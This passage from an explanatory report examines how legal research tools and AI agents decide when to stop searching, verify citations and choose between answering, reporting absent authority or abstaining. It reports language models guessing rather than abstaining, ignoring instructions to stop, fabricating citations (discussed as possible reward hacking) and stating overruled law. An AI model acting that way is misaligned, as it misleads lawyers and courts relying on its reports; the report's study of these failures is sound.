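In practice nobody knows *p* or *r* precisely, and the vendors do not publish *r*. The formula still shows what a lawyer has to assume to treat an empty result as proof. To bring a 30% starting chance below 1%, *r* must be about 0.98.

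Searching again helps a lawyer more when the second search differs from the first. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.4, one empty search leaves the 20% chance calculated above that an authority exists. If a second search is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons, the two together miss an existing authority 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. When both come back empty, the chance that an authority exists falls to 13%, and a third such empty search lowers it to 8%. But if the second search only rewords the first and has a one-in-ten chance of finding what the first one missed, a second empty result lowers the chance only to 19%.

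Searches for "text message", "texting" and "texted" would all miss the opinion that uses "SMS". A list of every decision that cites the Shift Notice Act would include it, because that list does not depend on how the judge described the message. Varying the searches does not make up for gaps in the database itself.

### How much experienced searchers miss

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known test of whether lawyers can estimate *r* from how well their searches usually seem to go. The experiment covered a collection of nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The software was IBM's STAIRS, a keyword system.

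Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software ran the searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search continued, through any number of revisions, until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

Blair and Maron then measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, for 40 of the requests. To estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed, they drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain them. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents had not come from their own searches. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits because the researchers did not sample the rest of the collection.

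The lawyers had no way to notice that documents were missing, because about 79% of those they received were relevant and each search seemed to have worked well. The missed documents used different words from the searches. One request concerned an accident, which people involved had called an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it began, "We all know why we're here". Another request was about "trap correction", which other documents called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these terms and stopped only because they ran out of time.

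They also explained why adding search terms makes a search more likely to miss relevant documents. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. The search then succeeds on that word 42% of the time. For a second word, with chances of 50% and 60%, the figure is 30%. If the words occur independently, a search that requires both finds a relevant document 0.42 × 0.30 = 13% of the time. With five required words, and both chances at 70% for each word, the figure is under 3%. Searchers add words to shorten a long list, so an empty result at the end of that process is very weak evidence that no relevant document exists.

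Blair and Maron's 20% is not a good estimate of *r* for case law, because their collection was full of letters and minutes with slang and misspellings, while judges mostly use standard legal terms and cite the statutes they interpret. Later decisions also cite earlier ones, so finding one case often leads to the rest. Blair and Maron noted that Westlaw had begun to add index terms assigned by people, which help when the wording varies. Nearest-match search should help too.

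What counts as success also differs. The searches for all 40 measured requests found something, even the one with 2.8% recall, because each request had many relevant documents. A lawyer who needs one good case can succeed with poor recall if dozens exist. When only one decision is on point, as is often true for questions at the edge of settled law, recall and *r* are the same number, and a search that finds a fifth of the relevant documents will find nothing four times out of five.

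The finding that applies most directly here is that people base their confidence in a search on the results they can see, which give almost no information about what the search missed.

### Sampling what a search left out

Lawyers who review documents for lawsuits now have a standard check for this. Before handing over the relevant documents, they read a random sample of the documents that the search or software rejected and count the relevant ones. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic document review, calls this an elusion test. If 1% of the sample is relevant, about 1% of all the rejected documents probably are too.

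A search can miss most of the relevant documents even when only a small percentage of the discard pile is relevant. If the pile holds 100,000 documents and 1% are relevant, the search missed about 1,000. If it found only 500, its recall was about 33%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing the discard pile alone can lead lawyers to overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the accepted documents as well. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, also recommends a validation test that samples the whole collection and estimates recall directly.

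The test does not work well when the search is for a single controlling decision. Suppose a lawyer reads a random sample of 3,000 opinions from a million that a search rejected, and finds none on point. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.1% of the million, or 1,000 opinions, could still be relevant. If exactly one is relevant, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. ACEDS likewise notes that sampling in lawsuits becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer.

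Blair and Maron's approach suggests a better version, because they sampled only where relevant documents were likely to be. For many statutes, a lawyer can do this with a citator. If 150 decisions cite the Shift Notice Act, a lawyer can feasibly read every passage that mentions its notice requirement. A decision about the Act is very likely to cite it, so *r* would be close to 1 for decisions in the database. For a question of judge-made law, there may be no comparable list of decisions, and the estimate of *r* remains a guess.

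### When an automated search stops

In some newer tools, known as agents, a language model reads the results of a search and chooses what to do next. Thomson Reuters added one, Deep Research, to Westlaw in August 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, it plans several steps, searches repeatedly, and keeps a log of the questions it explored and the sources it consulted. Dahn (2025), who heads product management for Westlaw, adds that it uses the KeyCite citator and the Key Number index of legal topics. That should help with empty results, because a citator and a topic index fail for different reasons than a text search does.

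Such a tool still needs a rule for when to stop searching. *Agentic AI for Legal Research* (2025), ZenML's summary of an article by Thomson Reuters engineers, reports that they found stopping "harder than it sounds", because one more search may find a crucial precedent or only noise. The fullest analyses take about ten minutes. Thomson Reuters says the research continues until the response is "complete", but does not explain how the system determines this.

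Experiments with other agents suggest that the decision whether to keep searching often has little to do with the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents general-knowledge questions and a search tool they could break, so that it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The agents whose judgments were recorded recognised 97% to 100% of these results as useless, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of the questions.

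The researchers also compared decisions made at the same step. An agent that responds to evidence should stop more often after only useless results than after a mix of useful and useless ones. None of the four open models did so without help. Telling the smaller ones how many actions they had left made them stop at the deadline. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to 16, those models used the extra actions and roughly doubled their searches, but did not get more answers right.

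Taking the decision to stop away from the model worked. The surrounding program counted useless results and, after five in a row, allowed the agent only to answer. Every model then stopped in response to the evidence, and doubling the limit did not change the stopping point. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped on the evidence without prompting, so stronger models may need this less.

A legal tool could borrow the counter, but not the forced answer that follows. Every question in the experiment had an answer, and Zhang and colleagues scored a missing answer as wrong, so an agent that stopped searching had to answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, forced to answer at that point, was right on 114 of 284 questions. A legal tool that answered from memory after a failed search would repeat what Schwartz did when he went from Fastcase to ChatGPT.

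Agents can also stop too early. According to *DoGBench* (2026), *SeekBench* found that search agents trained by trial and error answered without sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) addresses this by listing the claims an answer needs and stopping only when the retrieved documents support each one. This rule suits questions that have an answer, but when no authority exists, no document will support the required claim, and the agent needs some other reason to stop.

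*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) comes closer to providing one. Its controller tracks how many new documents each search finds and how similar the latest queries are. The agent continues as long as new documents are appearing. If they stop appearing and the queries keep repeating, the controller directs the agent to change direction, especially when part of the question remains uncovered. It stops the agent only when the search seems exhausted. This is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated searches, since the tenth rewording of a failed query adds almost nothing.

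A lawyer who receives an empty result from Deep Research therefore learns more from the log than from the running time. Ten minutes spent on variations of "text message" should barely lower the lawyer's estimate of how likely it is that authority exists. A log that also shows a citator search on the Act and a check of the topic index would justify lowering that estimate much further.

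## Checking whether an authority exists, applies and is still good law

A search result can support an answer only if it passes several checks. A tool that accepts a bad authority will give an answer when it should have reported an absence, and a tool that rejects or misranks a good one may falsely report an absence. A database lookup can handle some of these checks, but the others require legal judgment or more research.

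| Check | What a lookup can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the citation exist? | Whether the database holds a document with that name, citation, court and date | Whether an unmatched citation is invented or only missing |
| Does the source support the claim? | Whether the quoted words appear on the cited page | Whether the passage means what the tool claims |
| Does it bind this court? | The issuing court, its territory and whether it published the decision | Whether the passage is holding or dictum |
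| Is it still good law? | Whether an editor has recorded a reversal, overruling or amendment | Whether a later decision undermines it without mentioning it |
| Do equal authorities conflict? | The rank and date of each decision | Whether the decisions answer the same question |

### Whether the citation exists

A citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. Looking it up is easy, but the case name has to match as well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a real decision at that citation, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

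A failed lookup is harder to interpret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations written by language models. It looked up the legal ones in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and recorded any without a match as "unverifiable", not as fabricated. That label is right because real decisions can be missing from a database. For example, *Jones v. Gelb*, the First Circuit ruling on pepper spray, would have failed a lookup in the commercial databases. The study adds that a gap in the sources can make a real citation look fabricated, but never the reverse.

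Invented citations inside real opinions are a partial exception. Castel's opinion in *Mata* named the fake cases and attached the text of *Varghese*. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded that text and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image of the fake opinion and added disclaimers.

The two publishers now leave the invented citation in such opinions, since it is part of the official record, but they put a warning at the top and try not to link the citation to anything. By June 5, 2026, 889 opinions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw carried a warning.

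Finding a case name in a database therefore does not prove that the case exists. A text search for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" should return two real opinions that mention it, Castel's and the Fifth Circuit's in *Fletcher*, and a language model given a passage from either could copy the name into an answer. UNC Law Library also reports that both databases have occasionally linked an invented case to the real decision with the same citation. A sound check involves finding the case as its own document and comparing its name, court and date with those in the citation.

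### Whether the source supports the claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can recognise a real citation that does not support the sentence it follows. Verma took sentences from court opinions and briefs, left some citations unchanged, replaced others with a different case, and in a third group changed only the page number. The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the source supported the claim.

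The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. When only the cited page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In the errors they missed, the cited page discussed the right subject, and the models treated that as support.

Models that caught more errors often rejected more valid citations too. If an opinion had 50 citations and two gave the wrong page, then at the rates Verma measured, GPT-4o would catch one of the two errors and wrongly flag about 17 of the 48 valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would wrongly flag only two valid citations, but it would probably miss any given error.

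These figures probably understate what the models can do, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Stronger models have come out since. A wrong page number is also a much less serious error than the reversed holding in *Farris*.

Verma's intermediate test resembles a search on a question that has no authority. It replaced the cited case with another from the same document, so the subject stayed similar, and the models detected 74% to 93% of the swaps. Suppose a nearest-match search returns ten passages on the right subject, none of which answers the question. The tool must reject all ten to report the absence correctly. If it has a 93% chance of rejecting each passage, independently of the rest, it will reject all ten only 48% of the time.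 At 74%, it will do so 5% of the time. Both figures would be higher if mistakes clustered on the same questions, but a support check that seems accurate on single passages can still fail to recognise that none of the results answers the question.

### Whether the source binds the court

Much of this check is clerical, because a program that stores, for each decision, the issuing court, its territory and the publication status can work out which decisions could be binding in Raleigh. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested made errors that a simple table of courts would have caught. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited the decision.

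Another Westlaw error would have been harder to catch with a table because it involved two decisions from the same court in the same case. The tool correctly described a ruling by a Ninth Circuit panel but attributed it to the en banc court, which had overruled the panel on that issue.

Inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case, the wrong statute or a decision from the wrong court, contributed to 38% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI, 34% for Ask Practical Law AI and 23% for Westlaw's tool. Telling holding from dictum requires reading the opinion. Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand partly because they thought an automated grader would accept dictum as support.

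### How citators label a case

Commercial citators mark overruled decisions for lawyers, because courts do not mark the old text themselves. LexisNexis' *Shepard's® Citations Service* describes how attorney-editors read each new case and apply set standards to label what it did to the earlier cases it cites. The labels range from "overruled" to "followed", with neutral ones such as "explained" in between.

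The citator then turns the labels into a signal beside the case name. Vanderbilt University Library explains that in Shepard's, a red stop sign means a later court may have overruled or reversed the case, an orange Q means its validity is in question, and a yellow triangle marks milder treatment. The milder labels include "distinguished", which means a later court found that the case did not apply because the facts were different.

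Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* defines a red flag in KeyCite as a warning that at least one of the case's points is no longer good law. Its other points may still be good law, so a tool that discards every red-flagged case could miss a controlling holding and wrongly report that no authority exists. For partly overruled cases, KeyCite has a striped red flag that links to the affected passage.

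Statutes need a similar check for amendments, and a tool can get this right. One question from Magesh and colleagues wrongly assumed that a six-year deadline applied to retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, a federal law on fraud against the government. Congress had amended the text after the Supreme Court found it ambiguous. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the updated section.

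### Hellyer's comparison of three citators

Paul Hellyer, a reference librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known test of citator accuracy in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, Hellyer started with 73 Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984 and collected 357 later citations to them that at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite (Bloomberg's citator) had labeled negative. Hellyer then read the citing opinions to judge how each had treated the earlier decision.

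LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of Hellyer's study, reports that Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite all agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 cases, or 15%. They agreed on the type of treatment in about 11%. By Hellyer's reading, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

Some of these errors matter little to a lawyer, because the treatments that citators missed altogether were in unpublished opinions, which seldom bind anyone. Mislabeled treatments are more worrying. The US Supreme Court had overruled four cases in the dataset. Each citator mislabeled at least one of them, and one citator gave three of them a label other than "overruled". Hellyer also found that such an error can spread to the labels on other cases.

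The true rate of missed treatments may be higher than Hellyer's figures suggest, because the sample could not include a treatment that all three citators missed. But the sample covers one court and one month, and the vendors have had eight years to improve. LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, published a newer comparison, *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025), but it measures how much analysis each service supplies, not whether the labels are right.

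Researchers have begun to test whether language models could do the editors' work. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) has models classify how a later case treats an earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives a model an opinion that overruled an earlier case and asks which case it was. This is easier than a citator's job because the model is told that the opinion overruled a case.

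*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes automatically detecting overturned cases as an unsolved research problem, and cites an estimate that appeals courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The paper's retrieval tool searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives. Its designers considered including all state and federal case law but decided against it because they could not tell defenders which decisions were still good law.

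### When a case has no negative label

If a case has no flag, the citator has recorded no negative treatment of it. An editor may have missed negative treatment, as Hellyer's study shows, or may not yet have reviewed a recent decision. It may also be that no later court has considered the case.

Even an error-free citator can leave an unsound case unflagged. In the situation Thomson Reuters describes, Case A relies on Case B for a legal point, and Case C then overrules Case B without mentioning Case A. Case A therefore shows no direct negative treatment, even though it relies on an overruled case.

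Lexis+ AI applied the overruled *Casey* standard to a question about abortion and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was in the position of Case A. Magesh and colleagues note that the list of sources showed a positive Shepard's symbol beside *Reynolds*, so a lawyer who checked only the symbol would have felt reassured. KeyCite has an "Overruling Risk" icon for cases that rely on an overruled case, but only in the Westlaw Edge and Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel plans.

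Sometimes a tool states an outdated rule and cites the case that overturned it. Lexis+ AI stated a California rule on searching a car for a driver's identification, attributed it to *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.* In another answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Both *Lopez* and *Byrd* were still good law, so a citator check on them would not have caught the errors. The check has to cover the authority behind each statement, even when the cited case only describes that authority.

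Without a citator or a current database, a tool depends on what its language model learned in training. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes an administrative law exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, but the model's knowledge ended that May.

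### Overruled law without a citation

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had access to KeyCite, and Magesh and colleagues saw no citations to red-flagged cases in the answers they graded. But they found many answers that stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case.

One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. The tool stated the doctrine correctly but added, without a citation, an exception for cases in which the facts behind the equitable claim "fail of establishment". The phrase came from a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that appeared only in the search results below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this issue in 2004.

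Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, added citations in a second pass, and suppressed any that had a red flag. Thomson Reuters has not published enough about the design to confirm this. If this is what happened, the filter left the exception in the answer but removed the citation, where a lawyer could have seen within seconds that the exception was flagged as bad law.

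It is better to check whether each case is still good law before the model writes anything. If the overruled decision was the only support for the exception, the model should omit both. If a lawyer asks about the exception directly, the system should explain that a Missouri court once recognised it and the state's highest court has since rejected it, rather than just report "no authority found".

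### Whether equal authorities conflict

When two decisions disagree and one outranks the other, the higher-ranking decision settles the question. Lexis+ AI's answer did not reflect this when Magesh and colleagues asked it about the Family and Medical Leave Act, the federal law that entitles many workers to unpaid leave.

A worker who claims that an employer retaliated against them for taking leave must prove causation. Under the "but-for" standard, the worker must show that the employer would not have acted as it did without the leave. Under the "motivating factor" standard, the worker need only show that the leave was one of the reasons. According to Lexis+ AI, the Eleventh Circuit had "not definitively ruled" on which standard applies. The tool's answer cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* as an example of some courts using the but-for standard, and two district court decisions from 2019 and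 2020 as examples of others using a motivating or negative factor standard.

The coders marked this as a hallucination. *Lapham* is an Eleventh Circuit decision and controls there, while the decisions on the other side were older and came from lower courts. The answer was therefore a false report of absence, even though the search had found the controlling case and the answer included it. The phrase "some courts" put *Lapham* on the same level as two decisions that it outranked, and a lawyer who trusted the summary might have argued in a brief for a standard that the court had already rejected.

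The coders' explanation describes *Lapham* as the "most recent controlling case", but recency is not quite the right test. The first published panel decision usually binds later panels, so an earlier Eleventh Circuit ruling for the other standard would have made the question much harder, though the coders mention none. A program could have compared the rank and date of the three decisions the tool cited, but ruling out a real conflict would require searching for earlier panel rulings and having a lawyer read them.

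### Citation checkers

Several companies now sell programs that check the citations in a finished draft. Black describes a range of them in *Fighting Hallucinations*, a column for the ABA Journal. BrentWorks CiteSentinel focuses on whether the cited case law is valid. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and highlights valid and invalid cases in colour. It is unclear from this description how the program marks a real decision that is missing from those databases. BriefCatch RealityCheck combines a database lookup with AI analysis meant to find misquotations and misdescribed holdings.

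Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word, also produces a record of the checking. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) quotes Clearbrief's chief executive, Jacqueline Schafer, calling the report "documented proof" that partners met their ethical duties before signing. The strength of that proof depends on how many errors the program misses, and Black's column describes features without testing them.

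Liu and colleagues at Princeton independently tested the underlying technology, though not these products. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them: nonexistent citations, mismatched case names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misrepresented holdings. They added 300 descriptions of holdings written by language models. The best checker was an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 and could search legal databases.

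That agent found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was only 55.0%. F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so precision was about 41% if both figures cover the same set of citations. Roughly six flags in ten would then have been false alarms, and the proportion would be higher in a careful brief with fewer errors. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, since the agent also found several genuine mistakes in older briefs to state supreme courts.

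The agent's recall was 95.2% for altered quotations and 83.2% for misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% for wrong page numbers, partly because free sources often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. Liu and colleagues point out that litigants without a commercial subscription face the same obstacle. The agent needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking a long brief this way takes a lot of computing.

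A checker that works on finished drafts can do little about reports of absence, because it examines only the citations a draft contains. If a draft states that the Eleventh Circuit has not ruled on a question and cites nothing, the checker has nothing to look up.

### Judging answers by legal warrant

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes combining all these checks into one standard. It applies to each consequential claim in an answer, meaning one that could change what the user does. Such a claim has warrant if its source exists, supports it, applies in the user's legal context, is current on the date in question, and has the status that the answer gives it.

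In the main example, a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real, concerns appeal deadlines and sets a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so someone who asked on day 40 and relied on the answer would give up an appeal they could still file.

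The proposal would also have a tool keep a claim ledger before writing its final answer, listing each claim it intends to make with a source and a verdict. In the Raleigh case, before the Fourth Circuit's ruling, the ledger might pair "a text message is written notice" with the Sixth Circuit's decision and mark that decision as persuasive only, so the tool would have to narrow the claim. A source graph would record which court outranks which, when a statute took effect and which decision overruled which. A program could have caught the abortion error by following links from *Reynolds* to *Casey* and from *Casey* to the decision that overruled it.

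The framework includes "unsettled" among its verdicts and allows a ledger entry to record a "marked absence of authority" in place of a source. This is promising, but the framework's definition of warrant lists conditions that only a source can meet, such as existing and being current. The definition omits the hard part of reporting an absence, which is specifying how thorough a search must be before a tool may mark one.

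Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that building a first set of 250 test questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours. A first annotator would need 10 to 20 minutes per question, and legal review of difficult items could add another 20 to 40 minutes. They compare this total with the more than 200 hours of professional review that went into LegalHalBench, an existing test of Chinese legal answers.

The estimate looks low for judging real products. It comes from a pilot with 18 short answers written by the researchers, which yielded 42 pairs of claims and sources, or about two per answer. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer in the tests by Magesh and colleagues, and an answer that long would usually contain many more claims. The labels also apply only to particular answers, so each new product, and each update that changes its answers, needs new labels. Language models could draft the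 labels, but the proposal keeps lawyers in charge of high-risk claims because an automated judge can make the same mistake the tool did and treat a source on the same topic as support for the claim.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the source graph's most valuable links, which record which decisions undermine others. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own the fullest collections of these links. A public-interest developer would have to license that data or rebuild it, and would inherit errors like those Hellyer found.

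The pilot also hasn't shown that the extra work is worthwhile. It used six questions, and the researchers designed the faulty answers to pass the simpler checks, so it shows that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones but not how often real tools fail in this way. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept this, and say their proposal would be less urgent if warrant records rarely changed how tools rank or what developers think is wrong with them. A vendor could adopt the easily automated part without waiting to find out. Software can fill in a ledger's entries for existence, court, date and citator signal, and lawyers could then spend their time checking whether the source supports the claim.

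## Deciding between an answer, a report of absence and a refusal

After a tool searches and checks its sources, it may have one that answers the question, several that conflict, or none. It must then answer, report that it found no authority, or refuse. Language models tend to answer in all three situations, partly because of how developers test them.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea should still guess, because a guess might earn a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models work the same way. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".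 The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still put such a reply below an answer containing errors. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Some of the guessing starts earlier, when a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Case citations are probably similar, since nothing about a dispute over overtime pay predicts the volume and page where the decision was printed.

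Search helps because the model can read a decision instead of recalling it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. In those cases, a lawyer may need a report of absence.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the chance that the answer is right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

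c − λ(1 − c)

This is better than the zero for refusing when c(1 + λ) > λ, or

c > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, as on most benchmarks, any chance of being right justifies an answer. The threshold is 0.5 with λ = 1 and 0.9 with λ = 9. At a threshold of 0.9, ten answers would on average include nine right ones, which add nine points, and one wrong one, which subtracts nine.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark instructions include the rule that a model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same formula solved for the penalty. (For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2.) If a benchmark does not state the penalty, either a cautious model or a bold one can be judged better, depending on the penalty the reader assumes.

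Nobody has measured the right λ for legal research. It presumably depends on what happens to the answer. A wrong answer does little harm if a lawyer catches it in two minutes, but it can lead to sanctions if it reaches a court filing, as happened to Schwartz.

### What a report of absence needs

A low chance of being right is a reason not to answer, but it does not justify telling a lawyer that no authority exists. Let *a* be the chance that the tool's best answer is right, and *q* the chance that no controlling authority answers the question. The two need not add up to 1, because the tool may have missed or misread controlling authority. If *a* is 5%, *q* could be 90% or 10%.

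Suppose a correct report of absence scores 1 and a false one scores −μ. By the same algebra as before, the report is better than a refusal when

q > μ / (1 + μ)

If both penalties are at least 1, both thresholds are at least one half, so an answer and a report of absence cannot both qualify. If neither qualifies, the tool should search further or refuse.

The tool has to estimate *q* from the search, using the earlier formula for empty results. With μ = 9, a report of absence requires *q* above 0.9. If authority exists for 30% of similar questions, an empty result justifies the report when the search finds existing authority 80% of the time (*q* is 0.92), but not when it finds it only 40% of the time (*q* is 0.80). For a routine rule that courts have probably stated somewhere, even the better search leaves *q* far below 0.9. The tool's confidence in an answer may be equally low in all these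 cases, since each search found nothing.

Many systems have a single reject option for all of these situations. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the practice to a 1957 rule that machines reading printed characters should reject a character if no letter is probable enough. A single option makes sense for a smudged letter, but in law it gives the same response to an empty search and a disagreement between the Sixth and Ninth Circuits.

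*Cherry-pick Override* examined language models that judge claims against evidence and can label the evidence "insufficient" or "conflicting". The models chose "insufficient" in 69% of the cases where that was right, and "conflicting" in 77%. They could therefore usually tell the two apart, but they wrongly picked a side at similar rates in both kinds of case. A legal tool probably needs separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence, as well as some way to prevent unjustified answers.

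### Instructions to abstain

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer only if it knows the answer. This requires no training or extra data, but models often don't follow the instruction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a legal experiment in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, but most models wrote the argument anyway.

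The broadest test of this behaviour comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Several of their categories resemble problems in legal research:

| Category in *AbstentionBench* | A similar legal question |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | One that no controlling authority settles |
| The question has a false premise | One about a case that does not exist |
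| The model's information is out of date | One answered by a decision since overruled |
| The question leaves out something essential | One that does not name a jurisdiction |

Models did fairly well on questions nobody knows the answer to and much worse in the other categories. Results ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Model size made little difference. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was about as likely to abstain as the 8-billion one. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless abstentions, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

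Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, can make abstention worse. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, the models often made one up. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or lower.

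The written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. In principle, a legal tool could check the reasoning for doubt, but when Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, they got more false alarms, particularly from s1.1, whose training encourages it to second-guess itself.

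Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is at fault because it rewards definite, correct answers. That would fit the exam analogy, but the comparison covers only two pairs of models from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when they varied how much it reasoned. Their scoring is also limited for legal use because it counts "I don't know", a caveat and an explanation of a false premise all as abstentions, so a bare refusal scores the same as an accurate report of absence.

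### Checking whether the retrieved text is enough

A second method uses another model to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite answer to the question. If they do not, the tool does not answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, so the check can be done without the right answer. In the paper's test on 115 difficult examples labeled by people, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93% of the time.

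The definition would cause two problems in law. Passages can be sufficient even when they are wrong, so an overruled decision would pass unless a citator check had already removed it. It also treats contradictory passages as insufficient, so two opinions that disagree about text messages would get the same label as ten irrelevant ones, even though a tool needs both of those opinions to report the conflict.

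Joren and colleagues then used the gatekeeper to study how models behave on general-knowledge questions. Giving the models retrieved text made them more accurate overall, but also less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages often contained the answer. But models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text may make a model more confident. This is a particular danger with nearest-match search, which almost always returns some text.

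A strict gatekeeper would also block some correct answers. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, mostly because they could answer without the passages, and sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the gatekeeper's verdict with the model's confidence to predict whether an answer would be wrong. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%, though it made no difference for one model on one dataset. A strict gatekeeper makes more sense in legal research, because a lawyer needs a source to cite even when the answer is correct.

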